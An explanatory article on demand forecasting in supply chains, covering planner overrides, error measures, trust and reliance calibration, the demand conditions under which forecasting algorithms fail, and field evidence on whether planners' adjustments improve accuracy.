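# Telling planners when a supply chain forecasting algorithm performs well or poorly, and whether it calibrates their trust

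## What does a planner decide when an algorithm forecasts demand?

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of each product customers will want in a coming week or month. Manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers need the estimate because they have to buy materials, book labour and fill shelves before customers arrive. In many firms, software computes a first forecast from past sales, and an employee, the planner, can then change it, which is called an override. Software that plots past sales, produces forecasts and accepts overrides is a forecasting support system (Feddersen, 2024, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*).

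Firms keep a person in the process because a sales history leaves out some of what affects demand. Feddersen borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 imagined a statistical model that predicts who will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person. In demand planning, the broken leg might be a supply shortage or a planned promotion. Knowledge that helps predict demand but that the algorithm doesn't use is the planner's private information. The planner has to judge when to act on it, which depends partly on how good the algorithm is in that case. A firm can help through performance disclosure, which means telling planners how accurate the algorithm has been and where it fails. Experiments can test whether planners then rely on the algorithm more sensibly, but they first need a definition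 of sensible reliance.

### One planning cycle

In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) studied a British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company over fifteen years. Three logistics managers made the initial forecasts for about 350 products, looking two months ahead because the factories planned production that far in advance.

A logistics manager began the monthly cycle by cleaning the sales history. Sales can understate demand. If customers want 100 packs and the warehouse holds 60, the record will show sales of 60, and an algorithm fitted to that record will forecast too little. The manager used order data to correct for this. The software then extrapolated the cleaned series into a baseline forecast. One common method, simple exponential smoothing, moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest observation. With a smoothing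 weight of 0.2, an old forecast of 100 and actual demand of 120 give a new forecast of 104.

The baseline went to a review meeting, where managers adjusted it for market intelligence to produce the final forecast. This intelligence included competitors' actions, tenders won or lost, and farmers switching brands when bacteria became resistant to an animal medicine. But managers sometimes justified an adjustment by pointing to a recent pattern in the sales, which the software had already used. They could also override the baseline indirectly, by changing the algorithm's parameters or the length of the sales history it used. The meetings alone took roughly 80 person-hours a month. Some developers now want to automate this step too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on a large language model that makes the revisions.

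A final forecast still has to be turned into an order. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) distinguish the demand forecast, a best estimate of what customers will want, from the demand plan, which adds service-level targets, replenishment constraints and revenue projections. The service level here is the probability that stock lasts until the next delivery, and the retailers that supplied their data aimed for 98.5%. To reach such a target, a firm holds safety stock in addition to the amount forecast.

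Suppose the final forecast is 110 cases and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. A 98.5% service level then requires about 175 available cases, and an 85% level about 141. With 50 cases in the warehouse, the firm orders 125 or 91. If the planner raises the forecast by 20, the order also rises by 20. In some firms the software also recommends the order, and the planner overrides that number instead of the forecast.

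### What an error costs

A forecast that is too low leads to stockouts, lost sales and annoyed customers. One that is too high leaves the firm paying for extra storage and labour, and Fahimnia and colleagues note that perishable products also lead to waste and markdowns. Errors at the retail end can also affect suppliers. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe the bullwhip effect, in which orders become more volatile further up the supply chain and suppliers hold more safety stock in response.

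Ordering too much and ordering too little rarely cost the same. Suppose a firm can order a perishable product only once, and each missing case loses $4 of profit while each leftover case loses $1. The firm does best by ordering enough to cover demand with probability 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. Most planners seem to recognize this asymmetry. In a survey that Fahimnia and colleagues cite, 63.9% of forecasters thought forecasting too low was the costlier mistake. The order is the right place to allow for the asymmetry, and a planner who also raises the forecast "to be safe" allows for it twice. Fahimnia and colleagues report that forecasters often factor service levels into their forecasts even when told not to.

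### Measuring the forecast and the override

This example uses an invented product to show how firms score forecasts. The error is the forecast minus demand, so a positive error means the forecast was too high, though many statisticians reverse the sign. Week 4 includes a promotion that the planner knew about but the algorithm had no data on.

| Week | Demand | Algorithm's forecast | Algorithm's error | Final forecast | Final error |
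|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | +10 | 120 | +20 |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | +20 | 100 | +20 |
| 3 | 125 | 105 | −20 | 115 | −10 |
| 4 (promotion) | 200 | 110 | −90 | 190 | −10 |
| 5 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 150 | +50 |

*Mean absolute error* is the average of the errors, ignoring their signs. It is (10 + 20 + 20 + 90 + 20) ÷ 5 = 32 cases for the algorithm and 110 ÷ 5 = 22 cases for the final forecast.

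*Mean absolute percentage error* divides each week's absolute error by that week's demand before averaging. The algorithm's percentages are 10, 25, 16, 45 and 20, which average 23.2%. The final forecast scores 21.6%. Percentages let a firm compare a product that sells thousands with one that sells dozens, but the textbook chapter *Error measures* describes several problems with the measure. It is undefined when demand is zero. It can also give a smaller miss more weight than a larger one. The planner's 50-case miss in week 5 counts for 50%, more than the algorithm's 90-case miss in week 4, because demand was lower in week 5.

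*Bias* is the average error with plus and minus signs kept. The algorithm's errors sum to −60, so its forecasts were 12 cases too low on average, while the final forecasts were 14 too high. A biased forecast can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. *Error measures* shows this with demand that alternates between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 has no bias but misses by 1 every time, so it is less accurate than a forecast that is always 0.5 too low. Bias matters even so, because it carries over into stock calculations. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) notes that ignoring it risks both excess inventory and stockouts.

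Five weeks of errors are only weak evidence of bias, though. A common check is to divide the running sum of errors by the mean absolute error, and values that repeatedly fall outside ±4 are a warning. Here the value is −1.9 for the algorithm and +3.2 for the planner, both within those limits.

*Forecast value added* is the fall in error that one step of the process produces. The planner's overrides reduced the mean absolute error by 32 − 22 = 10 cases, but reduced the percentage measure by only 1.6 points. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, starts the comparison one step earlier, with a naive forecast that repeats last week's demand. If demand was 90 in the week before the table starts, the naive forecast has a mean absolute error of 50 cases, so the algorithm reduced the error by 50 − 32 = 18 cases and the planner reduced it by a further 10.

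That positive total comes entirely from the promotion week, when the override removed 80 cases of error. Across the other four weeks, the planner's changes raised the mean absolute error from 17.5 to 25. Gilliland recommends separate reports for product groups with different demand patterns, such as goods at steady low prices and goods on frequent promotion, and cautions that small differences may be chance. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, has the firm keep the forecast from every stage, because value added can't be computed from the final number alone. It also warns against ranking planners by their errors when some of them get the difficult products. Across real companies, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found in *Forecast value added in demand planning* that overrides improved forecasts for only just over half of products.

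### Trust and reliance

Forecast value added scores the result of an override. How far the planner followed the algorithm is a separate quantity, and experimenters usually measure it in three steps: the participant makes an initial forecast, receives the algorithm's forecast, and then gives a final one. The weight on advice is

(final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (algorithm's forecast − initial forecast).

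A planner who first expects demand of 150 cases, receives an algorithm's forecast of 110 and settles on 120 has moved 30 of the 40 cases between the two forecasts, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the algorithm, and 1 means the planner adopted its forecast. The weight is undefined when the two initial forecasts are equal. Outside the laboratory it often cannot be calculated, because planners see the algorithm's forecast from the start and never record one of their own. Firms can then measure only how often planners override the forecast, and by how much.

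Weight on advice measures reliance, which is a behaviour, rather than trust, which Lee and See (2004), in their review *Trust in automation*, define as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence, so override rates are poor evidence about trust. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a food manufacturer whose forecasters changed 91% of the software's forecasts and a retailer whose four forecasters changed about 8%. The retailer's forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. They may have trusted the software no more than the food manufacturer's forecasters did, but lacked the time to change more.

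*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, as researchers commonly do. These definitions suit a yes-or-no diagnosis better than a demand forecast, which is almost never exactly right. It is more useful for a planner to judge whether the algorithm's forecast or their own will be closer to actual demand.

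Judging a planner's decision by its outcome can also mislead. If the algorithm had a nine in ten chance of being closer than the planner's own forecast and then missed badly, the planner who followed it still made a good decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by looking at many decisions together. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the algorithm in which the person follows it. A person over-relies if that share is higher than a perfectly rational decision-maker's would be with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

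Calibrated trust is the attitude that should produce good reliance. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, as when a cruise ship's crew failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short is distrust and leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

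Lee and See add two properties of trust that matter for planners, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A planner whose trust barely differs between an algorithm that misses by 5% and one that misses by 50% has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. A planner with high specificity might trust the software's forecasts for tinned tomatoes and doubt those for ice cream, or trust the ice cream forecasts until a promotion starts.

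### The right amount of reliance, and the right cases

A planner can go wrong by following the algorithm too much or too little overall, or by following it on the wrong forecasts. For example, a planner and an algorithm might disagree on ten forecasts. Eight are for ordinary weeks, where the algorithm will miss by 10 cases and the planner by 20. The other two are for promotions missing from the algorithm's data, where the algorithm will miss by 90 cases and the planner by 20.

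| What the planner does | Forecasts taken from the algorithm | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the algorithm | 10 | 260 |
| Never follows it | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides the two promotions only | 8 | 120 |
| Overrides the two promotions and three ordinary weeks | 5 | 150 |
| Overrides two ordinary weeks and accepts both promotions | 8 | 280 |

The best and worst policies in the table both follow the algorithm eight times out of ten. A manager who checked only the override rate would judge both planners perfectly calibrated, even though the worst policy gives poorer results than never looking at the algorithm. The planner who overrides five times relies on the algorithm too little overall but still comes close to the best result, because those overrides include the two that matter.

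Guo and colleagues measure two kinds of loss relative to the gain available from combining the two sources well, here the 80 cases between the better single source (200) and the best combination (120). Reliance loss comes from relying on the algorithm too often or too rarely, even with a perfect choice of which forecasts to accept. For the planner with five overrides, it is 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375. Discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong forecasts at a given level of reliance. For the planner who accepted both promotions, it is 160 ÷ 80, or 2, which is twice the available gain. Their framework makes people pick one forecast or the other, whereas planners can blend the two, but the same distinction applies to blends. A planner who gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 every time has the same average as one who gives it 1 for half the forecasts and 0 for the rest, so an experiment that reports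 only average weight on advice cannot distinguish them.

### What a firm can tell its planners

The simplest way to tell planners how well an algorithm performs is to give them an overall accuracy figure. For the five-week product, the firm could say that the algorithm's forecasts are off by an average of 32 cases, or 23.2%. INFORMS's *Business forecasting effectiveness* (2011) points out that accuracy alone doesn't show whether forecasts are consistently too high or too low, or how wide the range of likely outcomes is.

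Accuracy by demand condition reports the figure separately for recognisable conditions, such as steady sales, promotions, sporadic demand or new products. The same algorithm misses by 17.5 cases in ordinary weeks and by 90 in the promotion week. The second number comes from a single week, and *Error measures* states that one error cannot distinguish a bad method from bad luck, so a firm would need data from many more promotions before publishing a figure for them.

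A firm can also describe error patterns, meaning the direction and spread of the errors. The algorithm's forecasts were 12 cases too low on average across all weeks, but they averaged 7.5 too high in ordinary weeks and were 90 too low in the promotion. A planner who learned only the overall bias might add 12 to every forecast and make most of them worse. Describing errors is also risky because people may turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still beats the alternative. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) and much other work call this reaction algorithm aversion.

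Known limits are statements about what the algorithm leaves out, such as the promotion calendar. In Lee and See's terms, they are information about process (how the automation works), while accuracy figures and error patterns are information about performance (what it has done). A firm can state a limit before it has collected any forecast errors, and planners can use the statement to decide which private information to look for. The firm has to keep the statement current. If it later feeds the promotion calendar into the software without telling planners, they will go on adding a promotion uplift that the forecast already contains.

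## Under which demand conditions do forecasting algorithms succeed or fail?

An algorithm's failures mostly follow a pattern that planners can recognise before the sales come in. Without such a pattern, telling planners where it fails could not help. Algorithms forecast broad totals and steady, high-volume products well, but do poorly with sporadic demand, new products, sudden changes and promotions on which they have no data. The evidence comes from forecasting competitions and tests on retailers' public data, and such data can mislead in two ways.

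### Two traps in the data

A forecast that is far too low can look perfect, because recorded sales understate demand during a stockout. If customers want 100 packs a week but a shop stocks only the 60 that the algorithm forecast, it sells all 60. The measured error is zero, so an accuracy report would list the product among the algorithm's best. The algorithm then forecasts 60 again, and the shop keeps missing 40 sales a week.

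*SupplyChain-JEPA* (2026), which presents a model for supply chain operations, describes how this bias carries over into orders. Correcting it is hard because nobody observes true demand during a stockout. The grocer Dingdong has released hourly sales for 50,000 product-store combinations, along with the hours when each was out of stock. To test their estimates, the model's developers hid some sales from in-stock hours, in blocks that resembled real stockouts, and compared the estimates with the hidden figures. Most public data don't allow such a check. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, used data from four retailers, but none of the data included stock levels. Accuracy figures from such data measure how well a model forecasts sales rather than demand.

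Percentage errors can also mislead when volumes are small, because missing by a few units produces a large percentage. If one product sells 1,000 units and another sells 1, forecasts of 950 and 3 are wrong by 5% and 200%. The average error is 102.5%, although the second forecast missed by only two units. Dividing the total error by total demand gives 52 ÷ 1,001, or 5.2%. In the journal Foresight (2025), Paul Goodwin discusses a survey in which companies' average percentage errors seemed to rise from about 15% to 24% over two decades. He cautions that companies had also widened their product ranges, so each product may have sold less, which alone could raise the average.

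### The M5 competition

The largest public test of retail forecasting is still M5, which ran from March to June 2020 on Walmart data. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes its design and results. The 5,507 teams received more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, along with prices, holidays and the days on which shoppers could use food assistance. They forecast the next 28 days for each of the 30,490 product-store combinations. The organisers added up these forecasts and scored them at twelve levels, from a single product in a single store to the total for all ten stores.

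Many of the series contain zeros, so the organisers used a scaled error instead of a percentage:

√(average squared forecast error ÷ average squared day-to-day change in past sales)

A score of 1 means the forecast errors were about as large as the usual day-to-day change in sales. Products with higher dollar sales counted more toward the score.

The best benchmark was exponential smoothing, with software choosing a version of the method for each product and store. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) points out that this benchmark beat 92.5% of the teams. The winner, South Korean undergraduate YeonJun Im, had an error 22.4% below the benchmark's. Im used LightGBM, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. A LightGBM model can learn from thousands of products at once, whereas exponential smoothing forecasts each product separately.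 Im built 220 models on different slices of the data and averaged the predictions of six for each forecast. The runner-up also used LightGBM, but adjusted its results to fit a neural network's forecasts of the totals. The third-placed team averaged the forecasts of 43 neural networks.

The gains depended heavily on the level of aggregation:

| Level | Winner's scaled error | Average gain of the top 50 teams over the benchmark |
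|---|---|---|
| Total for all stores | 0.20 | 40% |
| Departments, and categories or departments within a state | 0.37 to 0.47 | about 23% |
| Single products, across all stores, by state or by store | 0.88 to 0.97 | 3% |

A method that forecasts totals well can also forecast single products poorly. The runner-up scored best among the top 50 at four of the higher levels but ranked 48th or 49th at all three product levels. A planner who orders one product for one store would learn little from that method's overall score.

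M5 covers only Walmart, but its results probably apply to other grocery retailers. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) compares the M5 series with those of Ecuador's Corporación Favorita and a Greek supermarket chain, and reports only small differences. Sales of machine parts or hospital supplies may behave quite differently.

### Steady sellers, totals and single products in single stores

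Much of the gap between levels arises because random variation is proportionally larger when sales are low. If customers buy independently of one another, the random variation in weekly sales is about the square root of the average. Sales of a product that averages 400 units a week will typically vary by 20 units, or 5%, while sales of one that averages 4 will vary by 2, or 50%. Even a forecast equal to the true average could not avoid that error. Adding up sales from 100 stores that each average 4 units reduces the variation to 5%, because high sales in some stores offset low sales in others.

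Results from real retailers broadly fit this account. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested several kinds of model on nine data sets: the M5 data, one from Favorita, one of breakfast foods, and six product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. Their safest forecast averaged LightGBM with a "world model", a neural network that keeps a running summary of each item and updates it under the planned prices and promotions. On eight of the nine data sets, its scaled error was lower for fast sellers, the items that make up 80% of units sold, than for the rest. The difference was modest at Favorita (0.40 against 0.47) and large for Dominick's snack crackers (0.52 against 1.14). *Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce* (2020) reports percentage errors of about 20% across several levels of aggregation and about 30% for the narrowest product families.

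Two algorithms can be about equally accurate for daily demand but differ widely for total demand over a month. On the M5 data, Iyer and Dabbeeru found that LightGBM had a scaled error of 0.89 for single products on single days, close to the world model's 0.86. When they added up each forecast over 28 days, LightGBM's error was 0.95 and the world model's was 0.60. Daily errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, but small biases that hardly show in a daily forecast can accumulate. A planner who buys for a month may therefore need a different accuracy figure from one who restocks daily.

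### Sporadic demand

Some products go days or weeks without a sale. An algorithm then has few sales to learn from, and the usual error measures can give a useless forecast a good score. Suppose a product sells 5 units in three weeks out of ten and nothing in the others. A forecast of zero every week has a mean absolute error of 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. A forecast of 1.5, the true average, misses by 1.5 in seven weeks and by 3.5 in three, for a mean absolute error of 2.1. The zero forecast scores better, but a firm that followed it would never stock the product. The M5 organisers squared the errors to avoid this, because squared errors favour forecasts near the average.

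Many newer models forecast the median of their predicted distribution, which has the same flaw. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, point out that the median is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50%, so it can't distinguish a day with a 1% chance from one with 49%. They tested how well twelve models, all trained beforehand on large collections of other series, ranked the next 64 days by the likelihood of a sale. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, a simple profile of past sales scored 0.043 on sparse M5 series, and the best of the twelve models scored 0.013 higher. At Favorita, the profile scored 0.103 and the best model scored 0.023 higher.

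A small classifier that Schoess and von Wangenheim trained on the models' internal representations scored higher, by up to 0.033 on M5 and 0.092 on Favorita, so part of the failure lies in how the models turn what they have learned into a single number. But all these scores are still close to random. Iyer and Dabbeeru's models also did poorly at estimating the chance of no sale at all. They did worse than a simple count of how often each product had sold nothing over the past year.

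### Promotions

An algorithm with no data on a promotion forecasts sales as if the week were ordinary. Iyer and Dabbeeru measured this effect by withholding the price and promotion plan from models that normally use it. In the six Dominick's categories, LightGBM's forecasts for periods with a price cut or promotion fell by 44% to 73%. On the M5 data, which include prices and event days but few promotions, they fell by only 4%.

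The missing information also makes later forecasts less accurate. If the forecast was 100 and an unrecorded promotion lifts sales to 200, exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 will forecast 120 for the following week, but demand that week may well be below 100 because shoppers have stocked up.

Giving the algorithm the promotion plan does not fully solve this second problem. When Iyer and Dabbeeru added a one-period promotion and price cut to the world model's inputs, its forecast for the period after the promotion also rose on six of eight data sets. For frozen entrees, that forecast was 54% higher than without the promotion. Promotions also draw sales away from competing products on the same shelf, so Iyer and Dabbeeru built a separate correction for this into the world model. Their estimates of the promotional lift may be too high, because shops tend to schedule promotions for weeks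 when they already expect strong sales.

### New products

A product has no sales history on launch day, so an algorithm has to forecast demand from similar products or from attributes such as brand and price. Public tests provide more evidence about products with some history. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's study, items with less than 26 weeks of sales had higher scaled errors than both fast and slow sellers on all nine data sets, though the scaling is less reliable when computed from little history.

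Iyer and Dabbeeru also left a fifth of the items out of the models' training data, then gave the models those items' recent sales. LightGBM had learned to use each item's label, and it forecast only 66% to 93% of actual sales for the items it hadn't seen. Removing the label raised this to between 85% and 105%, but made forecasts for the items it had trained on less accurate. The world model forecast 89% to 104% of actual sales for the unseen items. They tested only existing products, not real launches, where errors are likely to be larger.

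### Sudden breaks and the VN1 competition

Most algorithms assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. When demand drops permanently from 100 to 50, exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 forecasts 90 after one week of new data, 66 after five weeks and 55 after ten, all of which are too high. A larger weight would adapt faster but would also react more to random noise in ordinary weeks.

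The VN1 competition of 2024 shows how much error an out-of-date average can add. More than 250 individuals or teams forecast 13 weeks of online sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. The score was the total absolute error plus the size of the total bias, both as a share of demand. The organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, reported the results in Foresight. A moving average of the last twelve weeks scored 80.5%, while the naive, no-change forecast scored 50.7%. The winning team reached 46.4% with a blend of LightGBM and two seasonal methods. Only eleven entries ranked ahead of the participant who submitted the no-change forecast.

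Vandeput attributes this to timing. The data stopped on 1 January and the forecasts began a week later, so the moving average carried the year-end peak into the new year. Had the forecasts begun a few weeks later, the no-change forecast would probably have lost its advantage. VN1 is therefore good evidence that a method's ranking depends on what happened just before the forecast, though only weak evidence against machine learning in general. None of the leading entrants reported using business knowledge or reviewing forecasts by hand, whereas a planner at one of the sellers would have known that the holiday season was over.

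VN1 also supplied no stock data, and only three of the leading entrants tried to identify shortages or discontinued products. Vandeput planned to include shortages in the next contest, VN2. The winner's report, *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), describes a model with inputs designed to account for stockouts.

A pandemic causes the same problem more severely because nothing in the sales history signals it in advance. Goodwin lists COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and rising tariffs among the shocks that can reduce accuracy, but doesn't estimate by how much. The shock also stays in the sales data afterwards. The fourth-placed VN1 entrant replaced sales during obvious shortages and lockdowns with a straight line between the periods on either side, so that the model would not learn from them.

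### Long horizons

How quickly forecasts lose accuracy as they look further ahead depends on how aggregated the sales are. Makridakis and colleagues found that over the 28 days forecast in the M5 competition, the top teams' errors stayed fairly constant for sales totals, where trend and seasonality dominate, but clearly grew for single products.

Errors are larger for forecasts a year ahead at every retailer tested. Iyer and Dabbeeru repeated their comparison over 52 weeks for the Dominick's categories and M5, and the average forecast had a higher scaled error on all seven data sets than in the shorter test. For cheese, it rose from 0.48 to 0.68, although the test periods were different. Some methods forecast a few weeks, then treat those forecasts as real sales to predict the next few weeks, so early errors affect later forecasts. When the world model did this in 13-week steps, its error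 for cheese in single stores grew from 0.70 in the first quarter of the year to 0.94 in the last. The world model was more accurate on every data set when it forecast all 52 weeks at once.

The forecasts in these tests used the shops' actual prices and promotions. A firm's annual plan changes during the year, so its long-range forecast errors may well be larger.

### What pretrained models change

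Since M5, researchers have built pretrained time-series models, which are trained on very large datasets and then forecast a new series without further training. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points, including web searches, Wikipedia page views and artificial series.

Foundation models such as TimesFM-3 have their clearest advantage on short histories. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 artificial series, generated so that they could not have been in its training data. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario. One scenario had a sudden jump in level partway through the history, so TimesFM-3 seems to adapt reasonably well to a break that has already occurred. Every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's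 error in at least one scenario, usually on seasonal series with only two years of monthly data. With four or more years of data, though, a classical method was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one type of seasonal series.

On retail data the gains are smaller. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested an earlier version, TimesFM 2.5, and two other pretrained models, and none beat the average of their two trained models on any of the nine data sets. Supplying the promotion plan helped TimesFM on eight of the nine. For breakfast foods, its scaled error fell from 0.69 to 0.48, close to the trained average's 0.47. On M5 the plan did not help, and TimesFM's error was 0.98, against 0.66 for the trained average. The trained models had the advantage of extensive tuning, while the pretrained ones ran as published. But all the data were public, so some of the pretrained models may have trained on some of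 the test data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a review in which only about 6% of 401 test data sets had never appeared in any pretrained model's training data.

Sporadic demand remains difficult to forecast. TimesFM-3 had no advantage over simple benchmarks on artificial intermittent series, which agrees with Schoess and von Wangenheim's results on real ones. Long horizons remain risky too. When forecasting more than 24 steps ahead, the three pretrained models that Ebrahim and colleagues tested predicted a decline in series that had levelled off. When Iyer and Dabbeeru gave Mistral's Timestral model the promotion plan, it forecast between 1.4 and 18.7 times actual sales over a year. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) adds that pretrained models can struggle when a firm's data differ from their training data. A better model also does not correct for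 an unrecorded stockout or a promotion that nobody entered into the system.

The table lists these error patterns alongside examples of private information a planner might have. Whether planners use such information well is a separate question.

| Demand condition | Typical error pattern | Cause | What a planner might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, high-volume demand | Small errors in both directions | Random variation is small relative to sales | Usually little, perhaps that a large customer is leaving |
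| Sporadic demand | Forecasts of zero that miss every sale, or a small average that is too high in most weeks | Few sales to learn from, and error measures that reward zeros | A customer's project or maintenance date |
| Promotion missing from the data | Far too low during the promotion, often too high afterwards | The algorithm forecasts an ordinary week, then treats the peak as normal demand | The dates, discount and display |
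| Period after a known promotion | Often too high | The model carries the lift forward although shoppers have stocked up | How much customers bought in advance |
| New product | Large errors, sometimes far too low | No sales history, or an item absent from training | Retailers' commitments, or sales of a similar launch |
| Sudden break | Errors in the same direction for weeks | Old sales still influence the forecast | What changed, and whether it will last |
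| Long horizon | Errors that grow, sometimes in one direction | Early errors feed into later forecasts, and plans change | Coming changes to prices, contracts or the product range |
| Single product in a single store | Large relative errors in both directions | Random variation does not cancel out | A local event or a competitor's closure |
| Past stockouts | Too low, with a misleadingly small measured error | The data record sales instead of demand | When the shelf was empty, and which orders went unfilled |

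## Do planners already know when to override?

In field data from manufacturers and retailers, planners seem to use their private information well in some cases but also to make many overrides that aren't based on any. The average gain in accuracy is small and sometimes negative. Overrides that lower a forecast usually help, as do some for new products and local events, but overrides that raise a forecast often make it worse.

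### Four supply chain companies

Much of the best evidence comes from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), which covers 66,068 forecasts and the matching sales for 1,536 products at four companies. Three manufacturers of drugs, food and household goods forecast monthly and overrode most of their forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer, forecast weekly and overrode far fewer. The table gives the absolute percentage error of the forecasts that planners changed.

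| Overrides | Number | Median error, before and after | Mean error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 20.2%, 17.6% | 29.1%, 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 20.7%, 15.7% | 46.9%, 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 21.2%, 43.2% | 32.1%, 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 25.0%, 20.9% | 40.9%, 28.5% |

Downward overrides reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward overrides at the retailer doubled the error. At the manufacturers, upward overrides lowered the median error but raised the mean by more than a third, because a few of them were very wrong.

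Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of demand, while one that is too high can miss by more. But upward overrides also did worse when judged only by whether demand fell on the side of the algorithm's forecast that the planner expected. At the retailer, 50.6% of upward overrides went in the wrong direction, compared with 20.5% of downward ones. The manufacturers' figures were closer, at 34.4% and 28.3%.

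Large overrides went in the right direction more often than small ones. Among the retailer's upward overrides, 61% of the larger half did, compared with 36% of the smaller half. For the manufacturers, the figures were 74% and 55%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make large changes only when they have strong information, and otherwise hedge.

An override in the right direction can still increase the error if it goes too far. If the algorithm forecasts 100 and demand is 110, an override to 115 halves the error, but one to 130 doubles it. About a third of upward overrides in both groups overshot demand in this way, and at the retailer these added an average of 29 percentage points to the error.

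Bad timing explains little of why overrides went in the wrong direction. If planners had been right about an event but wrong about its month, few overrides in the following month should also have gone in the wrong direction. At the manufacturers, 33% did, as did 43% of upward overrides. The later journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), reaches the same conclusion about upward overrides and attributes the errors to a general bias towards optimism.

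### Fifteen years at one of the manufacturers

The drug company in that sample is the one that Fildes and Goodwin followed for fifteen years, so its results are not independent confirmation. Before the review meetings, its logistics managers often replaced the software's automatic forecast with one that "looked right", sometimes by dragging the trend line with a mouse. Nobody had kept the automatic forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin recreated them with similar software. The managers' forecasts had a median error of 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for the recreated ones, so the managers' work made almost no difference to accuracy.

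The review meetings then changed 62.3% of these baseline forecasts. The median error across the company's forecasts fell from 17.3% to 14.3%, but only 51.3% of the changes improved the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin also compared mean absolute errors product by product, which avoids the problem with percentages. Upward overrides raised the error by 10.7%, and downward ones reduced it by 20.1%. Size also mattered, at least for downward overrides. Those of less than 10% reduced the error by 3.4%, and those of 10% to 50% reduced it by 25.1%.

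The managers had chosen forecasting for a formal improvement project because it took so much time and they were worried about its accuracy. But they looked for improvements within the existing process and never questioned their use of the software. The process changed only when headquarters wanted one system for the whole group and began introducing it in 2013. The new software stopped managers from altering the algorithm's parameters but still let them override its forecasts. One manager estimated that judgment contributed 30% of the forecast for established products and 50% for new ones.

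### Do better algorithms solve the problem?

The software in the four companies was poor. It used variants of exponential smoothing that nobody had tuned properly. At the retailer, even the naive forecast was more accurate than both the software and the planners. Some overrides may therefore have been reasonable responses to a bad algorithm, even if the results were poor.

Planners seem to notice when an algorithm gets better. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional model to an AI-based system. Planners made smaller changes to the forecasts as the algorithm improved. They also tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low, a better result than at the earlier retailer. However, they reacted more strongly to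 errors when the forecasts came from the AI system.

Planners who override few forecasts can still choose the wrong ones. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million machine-learning forecasts from a large European grocer, each for one product in one store on one day in 2019. Planners changed about 5% of them, and only half of the changes improved the forecast, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers work. Large increases were more common than large decreases but were often inaccurate, and on average the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

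Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in which forecasts planners chose to change. An error on an expensive or perishable product costs more, so these are sensible reasons to check a forecast, but they are weaker reasons to change it because the algorithm doesn't necessarily forecast expensive products badly.

### Profit and availability

A planner who raises every forecast could make them less accurate but still increase profit if missed sales cost more than leftover stock, so profit is a better measure of whether overrides help. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment in which a car-parts retailer let merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profit on average. An experiment is also stronger evidence than records of past overrides, because planners choose which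 forecasts to change and may pick the hardest ones.

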